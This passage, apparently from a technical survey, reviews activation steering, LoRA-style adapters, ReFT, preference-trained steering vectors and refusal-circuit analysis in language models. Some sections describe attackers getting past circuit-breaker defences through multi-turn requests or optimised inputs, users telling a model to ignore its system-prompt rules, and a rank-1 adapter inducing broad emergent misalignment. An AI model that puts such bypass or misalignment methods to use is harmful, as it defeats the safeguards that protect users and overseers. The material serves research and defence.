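The mask is needed because the three instructions differ, while the response tokens match one for one. Suppose the activation at some response token is (2,0) in the neutral run, (2.5,0.5) after the truthful instruction and (2.3,0.3) after the untruthful one. The contrast vector is the difference between the last two, (0.2,0.2). With α = 5 and β = 0, the target is (2,0) + 5(0.2,0.2) = (3,1). Training pushes the adapted model to produce this activation without the instruction to be truthful.

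Zou and colleagues used those values of α and β, so the reading vector did not affect their results. They attached rank-8 adapters to the query and value matrices in five layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model and ten layers of the 13-billion-parameter one. They used only the earlier layers of the smaller model because the later ones were unstable. The smaller model's ten adapters, two per layer, contain 655,360 numbers, about 0.01% of its parameters. Training took 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each.

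The instructions and responses came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, to keep information about TruthfulQA out of training. LoRRA raised the 7B model's TruthfulQA score from 31.0% to 42.3% and the 13B model's from 35.9% to 47.5%. Zou and colleagues call this similar to what contrast vectors achieved, although the improvement was only about two-thirds as large. But LoRRA needs almost no extra computation per answer, and it clearly beat a fixed reading vector.

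They also tested LoRRA on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that scores a model on the reward it earns and on how much it seeks power and acts immorally. The two instructions told the model to pretend that it was playing either a "power-seeking and immoral" character or a "power-aversive and moral" one. These are averages over 30 games:

| Model | Direction of training | Reward | Power | Immorality |
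|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Power-seeking and immoral | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B | No adapter | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B | Power-averse and moral | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B | Power-seeking and immoral | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B | No adapter | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B | Power-averse and moral | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Training the 7B model towards morality lowered its power score by about 6% and its immorality score by about 7%, and barely reduced its reward. Training in the opposite direction made the 7B model noticeably more immoral but hardly affected the 13B model. These effects are modest, and the test suits the method because the training instructions were about playing a character in a game.

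### Training activations away from harmful content

In 2024, a team led by Andy Zou adapted this idea into circuit breakers, a defence against misuse. The method is named after the electrical device and does not look for circuits in the interpretability sense. Its main version, representation rerouting, trains LoRA adapters on activations, as LoRRA does.

Training uses one set of harmful texts and one of harmless texts. If h is the original model's activation and h′ the adapted model's, the loss on a harmful text is

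max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. The loss reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one or further away. On harmless text, the loss is the distance ‖h′ − h‖, which keeps the model's ordinary behaviour in place. For a harmful text at (3,1), both (−1,3) and (1,−3) would satisfy the first loss. LoRRA specifies where an activation should go, whereas rerouting specifies only where it should not stay, so a rerouted model may refuse or produce nonsense.

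The defence should work however an attacker words the request, provided that the model's activations come to resemble those produced by the harmful training texts. In the original tests, it blocked most attacks with little loss of general ability. Later testers often got past it by spreading a harmful request over several turns of conversation or by optimising the model's input vectors directly. They also found that it made models refuse more harmless requests. Rerouting makes attacks harder, but it protects less than the early results suggested.

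### Training the edit instead of the weights

LoRRA and rerouting train weights to produce chosen activations. *ReFT* (representation fine-tuning) instead freezes all the model's weights and trains a function that edits the activations. Its main method, LoReFT, is based on a form of activation patching.

To patch only part of an activation, let R be a matrix with r rows, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Then Rh gives the activation's r coordinates in the subspace that the rows define. Patching these coordinates from another run's activation s gives

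h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh),

and leaves the rest of h alone. In LoReFT, there is no second run. As *ReFT* (2024) explains, a trained function of h supplies the new coordinates:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Here W is a new matrix, separate from the model's weights and the same size as R, and b is a list of r numbers. Training adjusts R, W and b to make the desired outputs more probable, so it needs examples of those outputs but no contrast pairs.

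Some of the simpler operations from the last section are special cases of LoReFT. Let R = (1,1)/√2, so that the subspace is the truth direction. If W is zero and b = 4/√2, the edit projects out that direction and then adds (2,2). If W = R, the terms Wh and −Rh cancel, and the edit becomes h + Rᵀb, which is an ordinary steering vector. With other values of W, the new value along the truth direction can depend on the statement's topic, or on anything else linearly readable from h.

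*ReFT* also describes a simpler version, DiReFT:

h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b).

DiReFT drops both the right-angle condition and the subtraction, which shortens training but slightly reduces accuracy. It resembles LoRA applied directly to the residual stream, although LoRA itself can't be used there because the stream has no weight matrix to modify. Both methods edit a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the extra computation doesn't grow with the prompt's length.

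At a width of 4,096, the methods train these numbers of parameters at each place where they act:

| Change | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Rank-4 LoReFT | 2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4 | 32,772 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on one square matrix | 2 × 8 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Whole square matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |

LoReFT reportedly uses 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The saving comes from using a lower rank and acting in fewer places. The formula itself doesn't reduce the count, since at the same rank r, LoReFT trains r more parameters than LoRA does on one square matrix. *ReFT* reports state-of-the-art results on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding, but not on arithmetic.

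### When an activation edit can replace a weight update

If such a small edit can compete with LoRA, perhaps steering could do most of what fine-tuning does. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when this is true. For a single matrix W with input h, a weight change ΔW changes the output by ΔWh, and an edit Δh to the input changes it by WΔh. The two have the same effect on a given input if WΔh = ΔWh.

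Most current models have an MLP with three matrices, which computes

W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h),

where φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies matching numbers. Adila and colleagues compared the effects of small changes, ignoring any term that multiplies two of them together. Changing the input to the MLP has an effect of the same form as changing W_g and W_u. (The two effects needn't be equal, because one edit Δh has to stand in for changes to thousands of neurons.) But changing W_d adds the term ΔW_d m, where m is the vector that W_d multiplies, and an edit to the input has no matching term. An edit to the MLP's output can supply this missing term, and an edit at the end of the layer can also make up for changes to attention. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the layer's output, which is a reason to edit at the end.

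Adila and colleagues therefore edit the residual stream after every layer:

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h),

where φ can also be left out. They call this steering, but the added vector depends on the input, as in DiReFT. They compared it with LoRA, LoReFT-style edits and full fine-tuning on six reasoning and question-answering benchmarks, using rank 8 for all three low-rank methods. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for three of their four models:

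| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Edit after every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

The new method came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% of the parameters, roughly a tenth as many as LoRA. Adila and colleagues say that it consistently outperforms LoRA, but LoRA was better on Qwen 3 4B. Full fine-tuning was also easy to match for Gemma on WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers per question, because the fully fine-tuned model scored 51.4% and guessing would score about 50%.

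They also tried replacing the matrices with one fixed vector per layer. With these vectors, the average gap from full fine-tuning was 2.6 points for the Llama model in the table, 4.7 for Gemma and 3.4 for Qwen. Letting the edit depend on the input raised scores by between two and four points on these tasks.

The equivalence fails even in a very simple case. A layer adds its computation F(x) to its input x. Let x be a single number and F(x) = max(0,x), so that inputs of 1 and −1 give outputs of 2 and −1. Changing the last weight multiplies F(x) by a constant, which can raise the first output to 3 and leave the second at −1. A linear edit after the layer multiplies the whole sum, so an edit that turns 2 into 3 also turns −1 into −1.5. The edit can also halve both outputs, which the weight change cannot do because F(−1) is zero and the second output therefore stays at −1. In a real model, x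 and F(x) may lie along different directions, and an edit can then partly separate them.

Since each method can do things the other can't, Adila and colleagues also trained both together. At first the two learned nearly the same directions, so combining them added little. Forcing their outputs to lie at right angles helped, but not reliably. In nine comparisons across three models and three tasks, the constrained combination was best three times and tied for best twice. The theory covers only small changes. Their method differs from earlier ones both in where it edits a layer and in editing every layer, and the experiments don't fully separate the two effects.

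Meral and colleagues tested how much of a trained weight change a constant could replace, using image generators instead of language models. They took six image models that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. They froze the original versions and fitted steering vectors to make them imitate the improved ones. The vectors stayed the same for every prompt, yet they recovered 90.0–96.3% of the gain in reward, including gains in drawing whatever words the prompt requested. A constant can do this because later layers combine it with the prompt's activations. Using the average difference between the two models' activations, instead of fitting the vectors, recovered only 12–79% of the gain.

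It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, but Meral and colleagues cite work by Sinii and colleagues in which steering vectors trained with a mathematics reward matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning. If this result holds more widely, much reinforcement learning of this kind may work by making a model use abilities it already has.

Models that reach the same training loss can still behave differently. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train an adapter that strengthens or weakens sparse autoencoder features depending on the input. They prove that its effect on a later linear layer equals that of a LoRA update that changes with the input. This result is weaker than it sounds, because allowing a different update for every input rules out very little. For any single input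 h and desired output change Δy, the rank-1 update ΔW = Δy hᵀ/(h·h) produces exactly that change.

On Gemma 2 9B, the adapter reached a lower preference loss than full fine-tuning, 2.46 against 2.74. But with the adapter, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.73% to zero, while the fully fine-tuned model scored 77.78%. The adapter was more useful for finding out what the preference data rewarded. It had reduced the loss largely by changing the style and formatting of answers. When Ferrao and colleagues switched off its changes to style and formatting features, the loss rose to 3.21. Switching off its changes to features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised the loss only to 2.67, even though there were more of those features.

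Putting a change into the weights doesn't prevent the damage usually caused by steering too strongly. Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors, LoRA adapters and ordinary weight changes, then multiplied each by a range of strengths. For every question, they had one answer that showed the target concept and one that showed its opposite. They used the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to measure preference, and the sum to measure whether the model could still do the task. With all three methods, preference rose roughly in a straight line at low strengths and then levelled off, while the sum was highest near zero strength and fell on either side. The sum is an imperfect measure, because it also falls when a model writes a different but equally good answer. Still, the similar curves suggest that the trade-off comes from how far the activations move. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that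 a strong push moves activations out of the region that later layers learned to handle.

### Training on preferred answers

Wu and colleagues focused on the training objective. Trained steering methods had usually learned by making example responses more probable, and they did worse than simply asking for the concept in a prompt. Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) instead trains on pairs of responses to the same instruction x. One response, y_c, contains a concept such as "terms related to apple trees", and the other, y, is an ordinary answer. While the steering is on, training increases

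Δ⁺ = (β/|y_c|) log p(y_c|x) − (1/|y|) log p(y|x),

where p is the steered model's probability and |y| is the response's length in tokens. The weight β is at least 1, and it is larger when the unsteered model finds the concept response much less likely than the ordinary one. This matters for odd requests, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. An earlier preference method, BiPO, penalised the steered model for moving away from the original, and Wu and colleagues suspect that this is why it failed at such drastic changes.

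RePS also trains the opposite case, in which it removes the activation's component along a steering vector w wherever that component is positive, and trains the model to prefer the ordinary response. Δ⁻ measures this preference. The total loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so it falls as either preference grows. Randomly varying the steering strength during training made the training more stable.

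Wu and colleagues tested RePS on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. A language model scores each response from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. The two Gemma 2 columns used different sets of concepts, and both Gemma 3 columns used a third set of 100, so the methods are best compared within a column:

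| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – |
| Steering vector, ordinary training | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

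Trained vectors scored more than twice as high as the mean-difference vector. The advantage of RePS over ordinary training was smaller, and it shrank on the larger models. A single vector beat both LoRA and LoReFT, which are more flexible, on the two largest models. At layer 31 of the 9B model, however, LoReFT scored 0.759 and the vector 0.624. Wu and colleagues say that a wider search for training settings might have helped LoRA and LoReFT, so these scores don't establish that extra flexibility is harmful. Prompting scored highest on every model except the smallest.

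Trained vectors had a clearer advantage when a user tried to undo the control. Wu and colleagues took 20 rules of the kind a developer might put in a system prompt and had users tell the model to ignore them. On Gemma 3 27B, suppression by prompt scored 0.275 when the system prompt came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. The RePS vector, applied with a negative strength, scored 0.734. Larger models are better at following instructions, including instructions to disregard earlier ones, but a user's text can't switch off a vector that software adds to the activations.

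Each of these vectors still needs a search for a good strength after training. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the strength α together with the direction v. This is difficult because α and v differ greatly in scale. In a model of width n, the entries of v start at around 1/√n and α starts at around √n, or about 1/64 and 64 for a width of 4,096. Each entry of αv therefore starts at around 1 whatever the width. The learning rates follow the same proportions so that both α and v contribute to the learning.

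Bao and colleagues also add the vector only at a few prompt tokens, as LoReFT does. This still affects the answer, because later tokens attend to the altered positions. They report that this works better on AxBench than steering the whole sequence, and that it better balances the model's general ability with its resistance to attacks. These results support Panickssery and colleagues' suspicion that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens would be enough.

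### A rank-1 adapter can misalign a model

A change along one direction can also do broad damage. In 2025, researchers studying emergent misalignment found that fine-tuning a chat model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as risky financial advice, could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They produced this effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines how robust the phenomenon is, using the same small setup. It freezes all the original weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and adds one rank-1 adapter with a scaling factor of 256. It also trains rank-32 adapters on all the matrices that LoRA can target, to see whether misalignment develops differently when the weight change is less constrained.

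A rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one vector, u, in the form (a·z)u. The model was trained only on financial questions but also misbehaves on other subjects. Since nothing else in the model has changed, the adapter must be adding u there too. Training could instead have produced a row a that responds only to finance, and the adapter would then have done nothing elsewhere. The effect of u depends on how this model's later layers respond to it, so u isn't necessarily a general direction for misalignment.

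Steering vectors can also cause misalignment, but software has to add them on every run, whereas a merged adapter becomes part of the weights. Subtracting the original model's weights from the merged model's gives a difference of rank 1, but only someone who has both models can make that comparison.

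## What a steering vector does inside the circuits

A vector added to the residual stream changes the input to every later component, so a successful steering experiment doesn't show which of them turn the added vector into different words. Circuit researchers can identify these components by activation patching between the steered and unsteered runs. They have learned the most about attention heads, whose calculations separate into two parts.

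### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head computes its queries with one matrix, W_Q, and its keys with another, W_K. If xᵢ is the activation at the current position and xⱼ the activation at some position up to it, the attention score for position j is

scoreᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ)/√d,

where d is the length of the query. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. W_Q and W_K form the head's query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head looks.

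The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from there. It consists of W_V, which computes the values, and W_O, which converts their weighted average into a vector for the residual stream:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

In the indirect-object circuit, the name mover heads' QK circuits make them attend to "Mary", and their OV circuits raise the logit of "Mary".

Now suppose that a researcher adds the same vector s at every position. Leaving aside the rescaling step, the head's output gains exactly W_O W_V s, wherever the head attends. The scores change as well:

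new score = old score + [(W_Q s)·(W_K xⱼ) + (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K s) + (W_Q s)·(W_K s)]/√d.

The last two terms are the same for every j, so only (W_Q s)·(W_K xⱼ) can shift attention from one position to another. A steering vector can therefore affect a head by redirecting its attention, adding a constant to its output, or both. It can also act through the MLPs or directly on the logits.

### Tracing refusal through three models

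Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, measured these routes for refusal in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, using a mean-difference vector for each model. The models answered at least 99% of 200 harmless requests without steering, and refused at least 97% of them with the vector added at every token. The researchers also tested the reverse effect on harmful requests, and some of their averages cover both directions.

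Both runs use the same input, and the steered run is treated as the clean one and the unsteered run as the corrupted one. Because a refusal takes many tokens, Cheng and colleagues compared the runs at each point in the response. They gave both runs the same preceding text and recorded the token each would produce next. Wherever these tokens differed, they used the logit difference between them as the metric.

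They then scored edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately. Patching up to 195,865 edges one by one would take too long, so they estimated the effect of an edge from u to v as

effect ≈ (u steered − u unsteered) · (average gradient of the metric at v's input).

The gradient measures how quickly the metric changes as v's input changes. Because the network is non-linear, they averaged it over ten steering strengths between zero and full. They built each circuit from the highest-scoring edges and tested it by steering the model with every other edge held at its unsteered value. These are the sizes at which faithfulness reached 85%:

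| Model | Edges from the steering layer onwards | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The edges left out of the circuit recovered almost none of the effect, which is good evidence that refusal steering works through a limited part of each model. But a circuit this large is far from a readable explanation. A person can follow all 9 connections in the string-closing circuit from Gao and colleagues' sparse model, but not 900, let alone 16,100.

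### Different vectors, much the same circuit

On Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors at the same layer, one by making example responses more probable and the other with a version of RePS, the preference method from the last section. Each model's three vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more.

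The overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the size of the smaller circuit, which can overstate similarity when one circuit is much larger than the other. But two random circuits of the sizes compared would overlap by about 15% at most, so the formula alone doesn't explain the result. The circuits were also largely interchangeable. When the researchers steered with one vector and let only another vector's circuit respond, most of the effect remained. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

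This finding has two caveats. The model generated some of the learned vectors' training responses while steered by the mean-difference vector, so the three vectors weren't fully independent. Also, a cosine similarity of 0.10 is low but not negligible, since two random vectors of the Llama model's width (3,072 entries) typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02 in magnitude. The vectors may share a small component that the later layers respond to and differ mostly in ways that don't affect those layers.

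A further experiment supports this explanation. Cheng and colleagues set more and more of each vector's entries to zero, starting with those for which a unit change had the least estimated effect on the metric. They compared this with dropping the smallest entries first and with dropping entries at random. The table shows how many of the 200 harmless requests Gemma still refused with the mean-difference vector:

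| Entries set to zero | Least effect first | Smallest first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 99.5% | 100% | 97% |
| 84% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 93.5% | 52% | 12.5% |
| 98% | 60% | 12.5% | 2% |

Averaged over the available vectors and tests, steering vectors kept most of their effect after losing about 85% of their entries on Gemma, 88% on Qwen and 96% on Llama. The remaining entries overlapped across the three methods more than expected by chance. However, removing entries did not make steering less disruptive. Gemma's perplexity on general text was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full mean-difference vector and 20.1 with 84% of that vector's entries removed.

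### Refusal steering mostly leaves attention alone

To separate the routes through the model, Cheng and colleagues blocked them one at a time. For the QK circuits, they ran the model unsteered before each new token, saved all the attention weights, and forced the steered run to use them. They froze the values in the same way. In two narrower tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the input to the value calculation or to the MLPs. This removes the vector's direct effect there, but leaves any changes that earlier steered components have made. The middle columns show the share of 100 harmless requests that the steered model refused. The last column is the average loss of steering effect across both directions of steering:

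| What they blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 97% | 98% | – |
| All changes to attention weights | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.83% |
| All changes to values | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64% |
| Direct effect on values | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47% |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.17% |

The losses add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap. For example, an MLP can respond to something that a head has already copied. Even with this overlap, the losses clearly show that steering towards refusal depends on changing what the heads pass on, but hardly at all on changing where they attend. This fits Torop and colleagues' finding that a steering strength suited to the values is too weak for the queries.

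The constant W_O W_V s from the earlier derivation therefore accounts for much of what the attention heads contribute. Cheng and colleagues call it the head's steering value vector, and they compared it with each token's output vector to see which tokens it would promote. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, all three refusal vectors gave words related to "forbidden". The top tokens for Gemma's next-token-trained vector seem meaningless when it is read directly (e.g. "disambiguazione" and "httphttps"), but several of its steering value vectors promote words about prohibition or harm. The researchers picked the displayed words by hand from each head's top 20, so the examples illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how often it works.

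The largest gap is that Cheng and colleagues didn't examine what happens inside the MLPs, although about half of the strongest edges in the mean-difference circuits lead into them. They also studied only one steering layer per model, in models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that some findings may be specific to refusal. This is plausible because refusals begin in much the same way whatever the request, so adding nearly the same thing everywhere could be enough. A behaviour that depends on finding the right detail in a prompt may well need changes in attention.

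### Vectors that improve mathematical reasoning

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained one constant steering vector per layer, using rewards for correct answers. The vectors nearly matched full reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning, which seems a harder case for a constant vector because every problem needs a different solution. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% with the vectors and 43.8% after full training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 25.8% with the vectors and 26.4% after full training.

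The untrained models scored 14.3% and 11.7%, but comparing against these scores exaggerates the improvement in reasoning, because the tests picked each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the untrained Llama always picks the most probable token, its score rises to 21.5%, an increase about two-thirds as large as the gain from full training.

To find out how the vectors work, Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at one layer at a time. The last layer is the easiest to analyse, since a vector added there goes straight to the output logits. In Qwen, the last-layer vector achieved just over half of the gain from full training, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When the researchers removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain, which suggests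 that much of that gain came from the opening word. In Llama, the vector made "Step" more likely, though the effect was weaker.

A vector added at the second-to-last layer still has to pass through the last layer. Sinii and colleagues tested its routes by inserting it at different points in the last layer. In Qwen, adding it after the attention step kept over half of its benefit, which means much of the effect came through the MLP or from acting directly on the logits. Adding it to the values of one head supplied the missing benefit, while adding it to any single head's queries or keys made little difference. As with refusal, the vector mostly worked without redirecting attention. The Llama results were less clear, because skipping attention kept about 70% of the benefit but no single head explained the rest.

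These results also limit what we can conclude from the shared refusal circuits. Cheng and colleagues compared vectors only within one layer. Sinii and colleagues tracked the changes that early vectors caused as they passed through the network, and found that these changes became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. Vectors with the same purpose can apparently rely on different mechanisms at different layers.

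Related models seem to share some mechanisms. Sinii and colleagues moved full sets of vectors between models of the same family and size. The best of the 14 transfers gave 94% of the benefit of the receiving model's own vectors. Only one made the receiving model worse, by an amount equal to 34% of that benefit.

### When steering does redirect attention

Researchers can also steer the queries, as Torop and colleagues do. The vector can then act directly only through attention, and the side effects can be severe. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) gave a school mathematics problem to a model they had steered towards power-seeking. The model's output stated that the price of the pizza was missing, although the problem included it.

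For each head, Luo and colleagues define the focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of the attention. Texts of about 250 tokens had fewer than 30 focus tokens. Steering the queries often moved attention from these to the remaining "tail" tokens, and did so more as the steering strength increased. Query steering works only by shifting attention, so preventing every shift would solve this problem but also cancel the steering. Even an approximate version of this constraint largely eliminated the steering effect.

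Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP) blocks only shifts of attention from focus tokens to tail tokens. In an invented example, two focus tokens have the keys (3,1) and (3,−1), and a tail token has the key (0,0). Leaving aside the division by √d, adding the steering vector (−1,1) to the query changes their scores by −2, −4 and 0, so the tail token gains attention from both focus tokens. The focus and tail keys differ mainly in their first number. Setting the steering vector's first number to zero gives (0,1), which changes the scores by +1, −1 and 0. Attention now moves mostly from the second focus token to the first.

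In a real model, Luo and colleagues estimate these key differences from a sample of ordinary tasks, find the few directions that account for most of them, and project those directions out of the steering vector. They do this only in the 20% of heads where the original vector would disturb the focus tokens most. Here are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the behaviours scored from 1 to 4 and the tasks in per cent:

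| Test | No steering | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and avoided most of the damage. But the comparison makes ordinary query steering look more damaging than it would be with more cautious settings. Luo and colleagues steered every head in every layer and chose whichever strength produced the most target behaviour, whereas Torop and colleagues had limited the strength to protect the quality of the text.

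SKOP also had a clear advantage in long texts, where a model has to find one relevant sentence among thousands of tokens. The test covered one model and one formatting task, putting the answer in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, the model retrieved the right information 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with a query vector and 88.2% with SKOP.

We can't assume that misdirected attention explains the side effects of ordinary steering vectors. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs at once, and Luo and colleagues leave this kind of steering to future work. Cheng and colleagues froze attention during such steering, but they measured whether the model still refused, not whether its other abilities recovered.

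### Activity and wiring as two descriptions of one system

Tracing a direction through a circuit combines two approaches that neuroscientists have often kept apart. Barack and Krakauer, who favour the population view, explain computation at the level of population activity and place the wiring one level below. But Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, argue that the two levels are inseparable. A neural manifold is the set of activity patterns that a population of neurons takes on, and these patterns often vary in far fewer ways than there are neurons. They say that a manifold alone only describes a computation, and that researchers need to connect it to the wiring to predict what a change to the circuit would do.

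Their best example is the fruit fly's sense of direction. A ring of neurons contains a single "bump" of activity, which moves around the ring as the fly turns. Theorists proposed a circuit that would produce this behaviour, in which nearby cells excite one another to keep the bump going, inhibition across the whole ring prevents a second bump, and two further groups of cells push the bump left or right when the animal turns. More than 20 years later, researchers mapped the fly's wiring cell by cell and found the predicted connections. Cheng and colleagues' evidence is weaker because they found their circuits by searching the models and had no theory that predicted the connections in advance.

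Most of the brain isn't laid out so conveniently, and single cells often respond to a mixture of things. Langdon and colleagues suggest that the link there is low-rank connectivity. In the simplest case, the matrix of connections between neurons is m nᵀ, the product of a column m and a row nᵀ. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* gives the resulting activity as

x(t) = κ(t) m + (terms from the inputs).

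The vector n selects which part of the activity drives the network, and the single number κ(t) sets how far the activity extends along m. The vector m is therefore both part of the wiring and a direction in the activity. A rank-1 adapter, uaᵀ, has the same form.

Despite this correspondence, researchers can't work out the wiring from the activity alone. Mice also have a ring-shaped pattern of activity for direction, but the cells that encode it show little sign of strong connections to each other, and computational models can produce the same ring through inhibition instead. Artificial networks trained on the same task can also have similar low-dimensional activity but different connections. So finding a refusal direction in Gemma, Llama and Qwen isn't evidence that they refuse in the same way. Cheng and colleagues compared the circuits of different vectors within a model but didn't match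 circuits between models.

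## When a concept is not one direction

Any two sets of activations have a mean difference, so a researcher can always compute a steering vector, even for a concept that the model doesn't represent along one direction. Suppose a concept is present in two inputs with activations (1,1) and (−1,−1), and absent from two others at (1,−1) and (−1,1). Both groups average (0,0), so the mean-difference vector is zero. A linear probe also fails, because no direction w has a cut-off that puts the present inputs above it and the absent inputs below it. The two present inputs have opposite scores, w·(1,1) and −w·(1,1), so a cut-off below both must be negative. The two absent inputs also have opposite scores, so a cut-off above both must be positive, and the same cut-off can't meet both conditions. The concept is still easy to compute, because the product of the two coordinates is 1 when it is present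 and −1 when it is absent.

A single vector also cannot move both absent inputs onto present ones. Adding (0,2) takes (1,−1) to (1,1) but takes (−1,1) to (−1,3), which is farther from both present inputs.

A steering vector can also work on average and still fail on many inputs. Let gᵢ be the gradient of some measure of behaviour with respect to the activation on input i. For a small steering strength α, adding αv changes the measure by about

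α gᵢ·v.

If gᵢ·v is 0.8 for half of the inputs and −0.4 for the other half, a strength of 1 raises the measure by 0.2 on average but lowers it by 0.4 for half of the inputs. Doubling the strength doubles both the increases and the decreases, and reversing the vector swaps which half moves the wrong way.

The two problems are related. If the behaviour is the product of the coordinates from the first example, its gradient at (a,b) is (b,a), which is (−1,1) for one absent input and (1,−1) for the other. These gradients are opposites, so any small push that increases the behaviour on one input decreases it by the same amount on the other.

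### Inputs that steering pushes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured steering on individual inputs instead of reporting only averages. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's opinions and personality, using Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen 1.5 14B chat. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that matched the target behaviour. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the question's steerability, and a question with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

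On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. For corrigibility, one of the easier targets, steerability varied considerably, but most inputs were near the median. For harder targets, such as a preference for short-term rewards, the inputs often formed two separate clusters. In some cases, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on one cluster, much as in the example with effects of 0.8 and −0.4.

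Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues had balanced "A" and "B" in their training pairs so that the vector would not encode the letters, but the vector's effect still depended on which letter marked the matching answer. Steering worked better for corrigibility when that letter was "B", and for a dataset about self-awareness when it was "A". When the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering generally worked better towards "Yes".

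Here the change produced by steering depends on the letter, and correcting the model's answer preferences would not remove that dependence. A model that always gives "A" an extra logit does so with and without steering, so the preference cancels out when researchers measure the change. The letter and the word explained much of the variation on some datasets and little on others.

Tan and colleagues also built vectors under one prompt and tested them under another, such as one where the user told the model to suppress the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked well under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average, particularly for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, although that correlation was weak. If this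 pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for steering, because people often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't normally do.

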